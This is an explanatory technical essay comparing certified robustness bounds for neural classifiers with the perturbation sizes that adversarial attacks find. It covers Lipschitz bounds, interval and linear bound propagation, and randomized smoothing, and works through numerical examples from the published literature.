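# Boundary attacks as a test of robustness bounds, and why a bound may not give practical robustness

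## What a robustness bound claims and what an attack can test

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the kind of object they show, or network traffic into harmless and hostile. Many classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can often change a neural network's output by changing its input very slightly. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of VGG-19, an image network that might correctly classify a picture of a tiger cat but classify it as a bus after a small, well-chosen change to the pixel values. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation.

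A robustness bound, or certificate, is a proof that, for a given input, no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. An attack is a program that searches for the smallest perturbation that does change the answer. A boundary attack searches along the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes, and needs only the classifier's answers to do so. Bounds and attacks both produce a perturbation size, so researchers can test a bound by comparing it with the size an attack finds.

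### Three distances

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it, so a robustness radius is meaningful only if the norm is stated. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, an image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. Raising each number by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of about 0.004 but an L2 size of about 0.22. Changing only one number, by 0.22, gives a perturbation of size 0.22 in both norms.

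The norm and the permitted size together usually make up the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is assumed able to make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that norm limits match real attackers poorly. It still asks for a stated threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

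The minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that alters the classifier's answer. In symbols, for a classifier f and an input x, it is

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }.

A certified radius r is a proven lower limit on d at one input. An attack distance a is the size of the smallest answer-changing perturbation that an attack found there. If all three use the same norm, r ≤ d ≤ a. The first inequality holds because the proof rules out every answer-changing perturbation smaller than r. The second holds because d is the size of the smallest answer-changing perturbation, which cannot be larger than the one the attack found. A weak attack gives a large a and a crude proof gives a small r, but neither changes d.

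Computing d exactly is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero, a known result cited in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021). In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) closely approximated d for a network with 72 hidden units. They started with the interval from zero to the distance an attack had found, ran an exact verifier at distances in between, and moved one end or the other until the two were less than 0.001 apart. Even for a network that small, the L-infinity search finished for only 38 of 90 cases with ordinary training. In those 38 cases, the attack's distance was about 12 percent too large on average, and in many of them the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the attack's distance.

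### A case where the answer is known

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The input (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so an attacker must lower the score by at least 20 to change the answer.

In L2, the score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weight vector, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit moved. The true distance to the boundary is therefore 20/5 = 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. In L-infinity, the attacker can lower both coordinates by the full distance, so each unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, and the true distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that the distance equals the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weight vector. The dual norm is the L2 norm for L2 distances and the sum of absolute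 weights for L-infinity distances.

A deep network has no single slope, so a bound has to use an upper limit on the slope (the next section covers how). Suppose the best limit that a method can prove here is 10, twice the true slope. The method then certifies an L2 radius of 20/10 = 2, which is correct but only half the true distance of 4. Suppose also that an attack heads off about 25 degrees from the best direction and meets the boundary at 4.4. An observer with only these two results knows that the true distance is between 2 and 4.4. The gap ratio, attack distance divided by certified radius, is 2.2. The bound contributes a factor of 2 and the attack a factor of 1.1, but the observer can compute only their product.

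### What each outcome means

If a bug in the same example gave a slope of 4, the claimed radius would be 20/4 = 5. The perturbation of size 4.4 would refute that claim, because one counterexample is enough regardless of how the attack found it. A weaker attack that found no perturbation smaller than 5.5 would not have exposed the false bound.

An apparent refutation needs checking, because the attack and the bound may not be comparable. An L-infinity attack on the same classifier found a perturbation with an L-infinity length of 2.86 and an L2 length of 4.04. It therefore doesn't refute an L2 radius between 2.86 and 4.04, although comparing the radius with 2.86 would suggest that it does. Scaling pixel values from 0 to 255 in one program and from 0 to 1 in the other causes the same kind of false alarm, as does attacking a slightly different copy of the model. Real refutations do happen. *SoundnessBench*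 (2024) hid counterexamples in a set of test problems and exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers.

If the attack distance is just above the bound's radius, both are close to the true distance. For example, if the radius is 2 and the attack distance is 2.1, the true distance lies between them, so the bound is too low by less than 5 percent. The gap may be larger at other inputs.

An attack distance far above the certified radius is much less conclusive. Either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and usually both are true to some degree. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that an attack's failure at a given radius does not guarantee that the model is safe there. Where exact distances are known, the looseness of the bound has sometimes explained most of the gap. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer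 Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed true L-infinity distances for small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the best certified lower bound was on average less than half the true distance. Those networks were not trained to be certifiable, which strongly affects how tight a certificate can be.

Passing this test does not prove that a bound is sound. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies the same comparison to models that predict a number instead of a class. Over 82 test inputs, the radius found by search averaged 3.4 times the certified one. The paper treats a ratio of at least 1 as evidence of soundness, meaning that the method never certifies a radius containing an answer-changing perturbation. For 18 further inputs, the search reached its limit of 5.0 without finding such a perturbation, and the paper counts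 these as "definitively sound". That is too strong, because a better search might still find one inside the certified radius.

### From one input to a test set

Published results mostly report percentages over a test set at one fixed radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation up to the radius. Certified accuracy counts only inputs that are correct and proven stable, and empirical robust accuracy counts those still correct after all the attacks that somebody tried. Every certified input is robust, and every robust input survives any attack, so

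certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Tjeng and colleagues could fill in the middle term. For two small MNIST networks, each trained for the radius in question, their solver found either an adversarial example or a proof of stability for every test image. Converted from error rates, the results in L-infinity were:

| Share of MNIST test images | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.4 |
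|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.11% | 73.87% |
| Empirical robust accuracy (gradient attack) | 95.89% | 60.78% |
| Robust accuracy (exact) | 95.62% | 51.02% |
| Certified accuracy (earlier method) | 94.18% | 37.51% |

Both approximations are good at the small radius. At a radius of 0.4, the attack overstates robustness by almost 10 points and the older certificate understates it by more than 13. The attack tended to miss images whose true distance was close to the radius, where one would expect a search to fall just short.

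On larger networks the middle row is missing, leaving only the interval between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network for an L-infinity radius of 2/255. It kept 68.39 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and their verifier certified 65.08 percent, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about three points. They had trained it with the help of a second network, the teacher, which kept 72.41 percent accuracy under the same attacks. For the teacher, the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and certified accuracy was effectively zero. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but its interval, from about 0 to 72.41 percent, is too wide to tell. *Compositional Curvature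 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "certification gap" for the share of correctly classified inputs with neither a certificate nor a successful attack at the given size.

Empirical robust accuracy must be at least as high as certified accuracy only if both are shares of the same set of inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports empirical robustness above certified accuracy in every comparison, but notes that it calculates empirical robustness over correctly classified inputs and certified accuracy over all inputs. This difference can hide a violation. If a model classifies 90 percent of inputs correctly and 80 percent of those survive attack, its empirical robust accuracy over all inputs is 72 percent. A certified accuracy of 75 percent would then be false, even though it is below the reported 80 percent. The study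 also measures the attack budget in L-infinity and the certificate in L2, which weakens the check further.

When several attacks are run, an input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If two attacks each break 30 percent of a perfectly accurate model's inputs, and no input is broken by both, the empirical robust accuracy is 40 percent, although either attack alone would give 70 percent.

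Even a correct certificate covers only a specific set of examples, as Carlini and colleagues stress in the 2019 guidelines. A certificate of stability also doesn't imply that the input was clean. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defenses, observes that an already attacked input can also receive a certificate.

### Proofs, probabilities and estimates

People use the word "bound" for claims of quite different strength, and a wrong answer inside the radius means something different for each.

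A deterministic proof covers every perturbation inside the radius, so if an attack finds one that changes the answer, and the test itself has no errors, the proof or its implementation contains a mistake. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to run attacks even where provable methods are available.

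Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, gives a radius that holds with a stated probability. The theorem behind it uses the exact vote shares, as Zhao explains, but in practice we can only estimate them from samples and attach a confidence limit. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the common settings of 100,000 samples per input and a permitted failure rate of 0.001. Over 10,000 test inputs, that rate allows up to ten wrong radii on average. An attack that found a counterexample for one input would therefore be consistent with the guarantee, but counterexamples for fifty inputs would be strong evidence that it had failed.

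An estimate of the robustness radius comes with no guarantee. For example, one could sample the network's slope at many points near the input and divide the score margin by the largest slope found. If the network is steeper somewhere between those points, the resulting radius is too large. An attack that succeeds within that radius shows that the estimate was wrong, but it doesn't disprove a theorem.

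### Why a test that needs only the label helps

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each input value changes. Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient may vanish, explode, change at random from one run to the next, or be wrong.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, shows how this happens. It trains one network with a "temperature" T that softens its output probabilities, trains a second network on those soft outputs at the same temperature, and then sets T back to 1 before the second network is used. The reset multiplies the inputs to the final layer by T, which pushes the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1 and shrinks the gradient to almost zero. The success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100 percent to 0.5 percent. When Carlini and Wagner aimed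 the same attacks at the inputs to the final layer, the success rate returned to almost 100 percent.

Brendel and colleagues then tried their Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted label. To fool the distilled network, it needed perturbations about 8 percent larger than for the ordinary network on MNIST, and about 50 percent larger on CIFAR-10. (These percentages compare the square roots of the squared distances they report.) They call the perturbation sizes fairly similar. That understates the difference on CIFAR-10, but even a 50 percent increase is far from the near-immunity that the gradient attacks had suggested.

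The problem was widespread. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. The problem has also persisted. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined a defense called Sabre, whose original evaluation included no gradient-free or label-only attack, and found that correcting one line of code was enough to break it.

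Gradient masking inflates attack distances, which makes a tight bound look loose, and it can hide the counterexample that would disprove a false one. A label-only attack uses no gradients and runs against the finished classifier, including its rounding and preprocessing, so it shares few of the mistakes that a certificate or a gradient attack might contain. Carlini and colleagues recommend it as a cross-check for this reason. An attacker with full access to the model should nearly always do better than one without, so if a label-only attack finds closer adversarial examples than a gradient attack does, that is strong evidence of masking.

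The check can also fail on randomized models. Brendel and colleagues hoped that label-only attacks would cope well with them, but the 2019 guidelines list randomized models as the most common kind on which the gradient-free attacks of that time failed. Randomized smoothing produces such models. Near the boundary its vote is close to a tie, so the same input can get different labels on repeated queries.

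## How robustness bounds are computed and why they can be loose

A certified radius must never exceed the minimal adversarial distance, so a method that cannot compute that distance exactly must underestimate it. Lipschitz bounds overestimate how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Bound propagation overestimates the range of values the network's units can take. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a vote over noisy inputs, and gives the radius for the least robust classifier that could have produced the same votes.

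### Lipschitz bounds

A neural classifier usually ends in one score per class, a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest one. The margin M is the lead of the highest logit over the second highest. Suppose that the logits, taken together as a vector, have Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, so that a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the vector by at most L‖δ‖. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the lead by lowering the top logit, raising a rival, or both. If the top logit falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2·L‖δ‖. The answer cannot change while this is less than M, so the certified radius is

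r = M / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama prove this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). For example, with a margin of 6 and a constant of 3, the radius is 6/(√2 × 3) ≈ 1.41. A classifier with a single score, like the linear one with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, doesn't need the √2 because the attacker has only one score to change.

The true L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which takes too much computation to find for a deep network. The usual shortcut is to bound the constant of each layer separately and multiply the bounds. This works because if one layer magnifies changes by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together magnify them by at most L₁L₂. In L2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

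This product is exact only if each layer's most stretched output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But the product of the layer constants is 2 × 2 = 4, so the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give. These errors compound with depth, so an overestimate of 50 percent per layer becomes a factor of 58 after ten layers.

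Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared certified radii with attack distances on MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer. The average L-infinity radius from layer products was 0.00263 for a two-layer network and 0.00007 for a three-layer one. The average attack distance rose slightly, from 0.129 to 0.148, so the roughly 40-fold drop in the radius does not mean the deeper network was 40 times more fragile. In L2, the radius fell less steeply, from 0.40 to 0.10.

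Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between the bound and an attack into stages for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The layer product was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, and that slope was 1.13 times the steepest one they found near the input. The distance an attack reached was 1.82 times the radius computed from the local slope. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 82. The split is approximate, since steeper slopes may exist that nobody found and the factor of 1.82 includes the attack's own error, but the layer product is clearly responsible for most of the gap.

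They then trained the same kind of network to have a large margin relative to L, by adding √2·cL to every wrong logit during training, where c is the target radius. The three factors shrank to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, above the median attack distance for the ordinary network (0.97). The formula was the same in both cases, so the looseness of a Lipschitz bound depends heavily on the network.

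### Why a ReLU network cannot have a tight layer product for |x|

Training cannot remove all of the looseness. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show this with the absolute value |x|, which never changes faster than its input and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

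The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. In L-infinity, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit, which is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the last. In L2, both layers have a constant of √2, so the product is 2 in either norm. The two units are never active at the same time, but the product allows for both increasing at their maximum rate at once. A classifier that answers "yes" when |x| is greater than 1 has a score of |x| − 1. At x = 3, the score and the true distance to the boundary are both 2, but the layer product certifies a radius of only 1.

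However a ReLU network computing |x| is written, its layer constants multiply to at least 2. To prove this, we can take a function of one variable and add up the absolute slope at the far left, the absolute slope at the far right, and the size of every change in slope in between. For |x| this total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and for a straight line of slope s it is 2|s|. Applying a ReLU cannot increase the total, and the total of a weighted sum of units is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. So a network whose layer constants multiply to k has a total of at most 2k, and k must be at least 2 to reach the total of 4 for |x|.

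By the same count, a zigzag with n corners and slopes of +1 and −1 has a total of 2n + 2, so its layer product is at least n + 1. With nine corners, the bound is at least ten times too high, because the function is never steeper than 1.

The proof covers the L-infinity norm. Huster and colleagues extend the limit to L2 using an inequality between the two matrix norms, but the first layer of their example violates that inequality, with a constant of 1 in L-infinity and √2 in L2. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) gives a correct proof for L2. It shows that a network is linear if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, every activation function acts on one unit at a time and never decreases, and the network has slope 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU network with a layer product of 1 therefore cannot compute |x| in L2 either.

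One response is to bound two layers together. For each pattern of units being on or off, the two layers reduce to a single matrix, and the largest norm over all patterns is a valid constant. For |x|, the patterns give slopes of 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the bound is exactly 1. The bound can still be loose when it includes patterns that no input produces. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has a true constant of 1, but the impossible pattern with both units on has a slope of 2. The number of patterns also doubles with every unit, so in practice one has to bound the maximum instead of computing it.

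### Sorting and N-activations

Anil and colleagues instead changed the activation function to one that sorts its inputs. The slope of the whole network is the product of the slopes of its layers, so if no layer may have a constant above 1 and the network must have slope 1, every layer must have slope 1. A ReLU has slope 0 when it is off. Sorting keeps the slope at 1 because it only reorders its inputs. The simplest version, MaxMin, takes a pair of numbers and returns the larger one followed by the smaller.

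MaxMin fixes the |x| example. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers have an L2 constant of 1, so the layer product is 1.

MaxMin networks still cannot represent a slightly more complicated function, described by Prach and Lampert (2023) in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*. The function is a zigzag that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and then rises again. To make a corner, a MaxMin network has to fold its input, which gives points on opposite sides of the fold the same value in one coordinate. Later layers cannot magnify distances, so the outputs for such a pair of points differ by less than the inputs do, and by a fixed percentage however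 far apart the points are. The zigzag's shortfall shrinks with distance instead. Between −100 and 100 it rises by 198, which is 99 percent of the distance, and the percentage approaches 100 for points further apart.

To fix this, Prach and Lampert use the zigzag itself as the activation function and let the network learn where its corners are. They prove that networks with this N-activation can express every one-dimensional function that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and finitely many straight pieces. In practice, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 improved over MaxMin in seven of nine comparisons, but by at most 0.9 percentage points. The inability to express the zigzag was evidently not what limited these networks' accuracy, as Prach and Lampert also conclude.

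### A limit that remains when L is exact

All these remedies aim at a better value of L. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, considers the case where L is already exact. For example, a classifier with the score max(x₁, x₂) answers "yes" when at least one of its two inputs is positive. Its L2 constant is 1, and a MaxMin network can compute it with a layer product of 1. At the input (1, 1) the score is 1, so the certified radius is 1, but the nearest "no" is at (0, 0), which is √2 (about 1.41) away. With d inputs, the certified radius at (1, …, 1) is still 1 while the true distance is √d, which would be about 55 for as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image has.

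The corner in the decision boundary causes the problem. Points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc, but the points that a Lipschitz bound can only just certify form a level line of the score. If the network is piecewise linear, as networks built from ReLU, MaxMin or N-activations are, that line consists of straight segments. Leino proves that Lipschitz certification therefore cannot recover the robust region exactly for some decision boundaries that such networks can represent. More of the robust region is lost in high dimensions. With ten inputs and a required radius of 1, the classifier above certifies nothing inside the cube where all inputs lie between 0 and 1, although only 0.25 percent of that cube is closer than 1 to a "no".

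More units can approximate the arc with many short segments. In a two-dimensional test, two hidden units were enough to draw the ideal boundary, but Leino needed 200 to certify nearly all of the points. Without the restriction to straight pieces, the limit disappears because the score can be the distance to the boundary, which makes the bound exact everywhere. Leino therefore recommends smooth activation functions, but this is a proposal for research, since knowing that a suitable function exists isn't enough to train a network to compute it.

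In the data sets, images of different classes are far enough apart to allow large robustness bounds. Huster and colleagues report that 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 away, in L-infinity distance, from the nearest image of another class. A function with a suitable Lipschitz constant could therefore certify those images against perturbations of up to 0.196. However, the function in their proof memorizes the images and would probably do badly on new ones.

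### Bound propagation

A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space has to allow for slopes far from the image in question. Bound propagation looks only at the inputs within the radius, and follows all of them through the network at once. It starts with an interval for each input value, such as the pixel value plus or minus ε, and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. Take a unit z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b whose inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Its lower limit pairs each positive weight with the low end of its input and each negative weight with the high end:

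z_low = Σ(wᵢ > 0) wᵢlᵢ + Σ(wᵢ < 0) wᵢuᵢ + b.

Swapping l and u gives the upper limit z_high. A ReLU then maps the interval [z_low, z_high] to [max(0, z_low), max(0, z_high)]. If the lower limit on the correct logit minus each rival logit is positive at the output, no L-infinity perturbation up to ε can change the predicted class. A binary search over ε finds the largest radius the method can certify.

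According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), calculating intervals for the entire network takes only about as much computation as running it four times. But an interval gives the range where a value can lie, not what the value depends on. Suppose a network computes x − x for x between −1 and 1. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [−1, 1] from [−1, 1] and gets [−2, 2]. The lower bound of −2 comes from using −1 for the first x and 1 for the second. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar example to explain this problem, which is known as the dependency problem.

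Suppose a classifier's margin is 1 + (x − x), and an attacker can change x, which starts at 0, by up to ε. The margin is always 1, so no perturbation changes the answer and the true distance to the decision boundary is infinite. But interval arithmetic gives a margin of [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε], which stays above zero only while ε is less than 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5.

Interval bounds are also loose because intervals can only describe boxes. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. Rotating that box and enclosing it in a new one raises the factor to 2. After eight such steps, the original square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide. Computing interval bounds for a deep network repeats this kind of step at every layer, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes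 that the overestimates grow from layer to layer.

Choosing better weights cannot always overcome the limits of interval arithmetic. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some data sets of just three points on a line, no ReLU network allows intervals to certify everything one would want certified.

### Linear relaxations

Carrying formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers remedies the lost dependence. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* with a toy network that steers an aircraft. The inputs are a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. The hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The output must stay below 20 for the network to be safe.

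With intervals, 2x + 3y lies in [11, 27] and x + y in [5, 11], so the difference lies in [0, 22] and the safety check fails. The value 22 would require x and y to be at their highest in one unit and at their lowest in the other. Subtracting the formulas first gives x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], and the check succeeds. Cutting the input range into smaller pieces and bounding each separately can also tighten the bound. Here, bisection narrows the interval from [0, 22] to [2, 20].

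The formulas stay exact as long as every ReLU is certain to be on or certain to be off. If a unit's input y can be anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, a single linear formula no longer describes the ReLU. Weng and colleagues enclose it between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

For y between −1 and 1, the lines are y/2 and y/2 + ½. The network's output then lies between two linear functions of the original input, and the lowest value of a linear function over a small ball or box is easy to find.

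These lines restore the dependence on the input but add their own error. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but intervals give [−1, 1]. With the two lines, the terms in x cancel but the ½ remains, so the result is [−½, ½]. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on the same range, intervals give [0, 2] and the lines give the exact range, [0, 1]. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) names the same two sources of looseness, lost dependence and the enclosure of the activation function.

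The vertical gap between the lines is −ul/(u − l), so it widens as the unit's range grows in both directions. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* uses this gap to derive an upper limit on the bound's total error. A larger radius widens the ranges and leaves more units undecided. This may be why the earlier certificates that Tjeng and colleagues tested were close to the truth at a radius of 0.1 and far from it at 0.4.

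Weng and colleagues compared their method, Fast-Lin, with exact distances on networks small enough for those distances to be computed. The table shows average L-infinity distances over 100 MNIST images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the attacker's target.

| | 2 layers of 20 units | 3 layers of 20 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 3 layers of 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, Fast-Lin | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
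| Certified, linear programming | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Exact | 0.078 | 0.068 | too slow | too slow |
| Attack | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.129 | 0.148 |

On the smallest network, the exact distance is 2.5 times the certified radius, and the attack overshoots the exact distance by only 4 percent. With a third layer, the exact distance is 3 times the certified radius, and the attack overshoots it by 19 percent. For the large networks, we only know that the attack distance is between four and seven times the certified radius. If they behave like the small ones, most of that gap comes from the looseness of the bound.

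Linear programming, which uses an optimization solver in place of Fast-Lin's direct formula, improved these numbers only slightly. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether more computing would help. They used more than 22 CPU-years to find the best possible bound of the type that encloses each ReLU separately in the tightest convex shape around its graph. The gap between the bounds and the attack results hardly narrowed. The bounds were therefore loose because of the enclosure itself, not because of the shortcuts that fast methods take when they work with it.

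*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame this barrier with a tighter enclosure that still handles one unit at a time. A fast method based on this enclosure outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) show in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that more precise relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of one variable. But they also prove that, for some simple convex functions of several variables, even the most precise single-unit relaxation cannot exactly analyze any ReLU network that expresses them.

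Tighter bounds generally take more computation. They can be obtained by solving a separate optimization problem for the range of each unit, or by propagating more complicated shapes than boxes. For linear bounds, the computation needed to find every intermediate range grows in proportion to the number of input values, and even small images have thousands. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) surveys the available methods, up to polynomial approximations, and still describes the dependency problem as fundamental.

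Exact solvers avoid the looseness by considering the on and off states of undecided units separately, but the number of combinations can double with each such unit. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no polynomial-time method can always come within a factor of about ln n of the true L1 distance, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9. This result concerns the worst case, and fast methods can do much better on a network trained to be easy to certify.

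### Randomized smoothing

Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation both have to analyse the network's weights, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and answers with the class that f is most likely to give. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB that of the second most likely. Then no L2 perturbation smaller than

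R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the answer of g. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16.

We know only that the base classifier f gives class A on 99 percent of the noisy copies of x, so the proof for two classes finds the classifier with that percentage that would lose the most votes under a given perturbation δ. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of copies. In the worst case, the 1 percent of copies not classified as A all lie on the side the cloud moves towards, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. If the cloud moves by 1, class A keeps 63 percent of the votes. If it moves by 1.16, the vote is tied. With any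 other base classifier that has the same 99 percent, class A keeps at least as many votes.

Cohen and colleagues also point to a later result that turns the formula into a Lipschitz bound. Smoothing gives Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is, so this limit does not grow with network depth. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount, so class A keeps its lead at least until ‖δ‖ reaches R.

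Because smoothing does not depend on the network's structure, it can certify much larger models. In 2019, it was the only certified defense anyone had made work on ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of their ImageNet test images for an L2 radius of 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

### What sampling costs

To estimate pA, Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence limit for that class's probability, usually with a failure rate of α = 0.001. To be safe, they assign all the remaining probability to one other class by setting pB = 1 − pA, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

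The simplified formula assigns all the remaining votes to one other class, which can make the certified radius much smaller when the votes are spread over many classes. If the most likely class has 60 percent of the votes and no other class has more than 10 percent, the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.38, and the simplified formula gives 0.13. If the most likely class has less than half of the votes, the simplified formula can't certify any radius, even if that class is far ahead.

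The confidence limit also caps the radius that can be certified. Suppose f gives every input the same class, so the true distance is infinite and all n samples agree. If the true share were p, all n samples would still agree with probability pⁿ, so we can rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is less than α. The lower limit is therefore α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. With these settings, the method cannot certify a radius above about 3.81σ, however robust the classifier is.

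For σ = 0.25, the ceiling on the certified radius is 0.95, so a plot of certified accuracy against radius falls to zero there for any model. More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, roughly twice the 10⁵ that Cohen and colleagues give, and a million would bring it to about 4.35σ. Away from the ceiling, the loss is small. If the true share is 0.99, estimating it from 100,000 samples typically shortens the radius by less than 2 percent.

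### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Even if f has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.001 from x, g can still have a certified radius of 1.16, because that example has almost no weight in g's vote. An attack on f therefore doesn't test the bound.

The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has a length of σ√3072, or about 28, while the radius is only 1.16. Because f has to recognize very noisy images, Cohen and colleagues train it on them.

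A user of g also gets a sampled vote instead of the exact one, and the prediction procedure abstains when the sampled vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12 percent of ordinary images with 100 samples and on 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving the input almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The majority class doesn't change there, but the procedure will often abstain.

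### Tight for the worst case only

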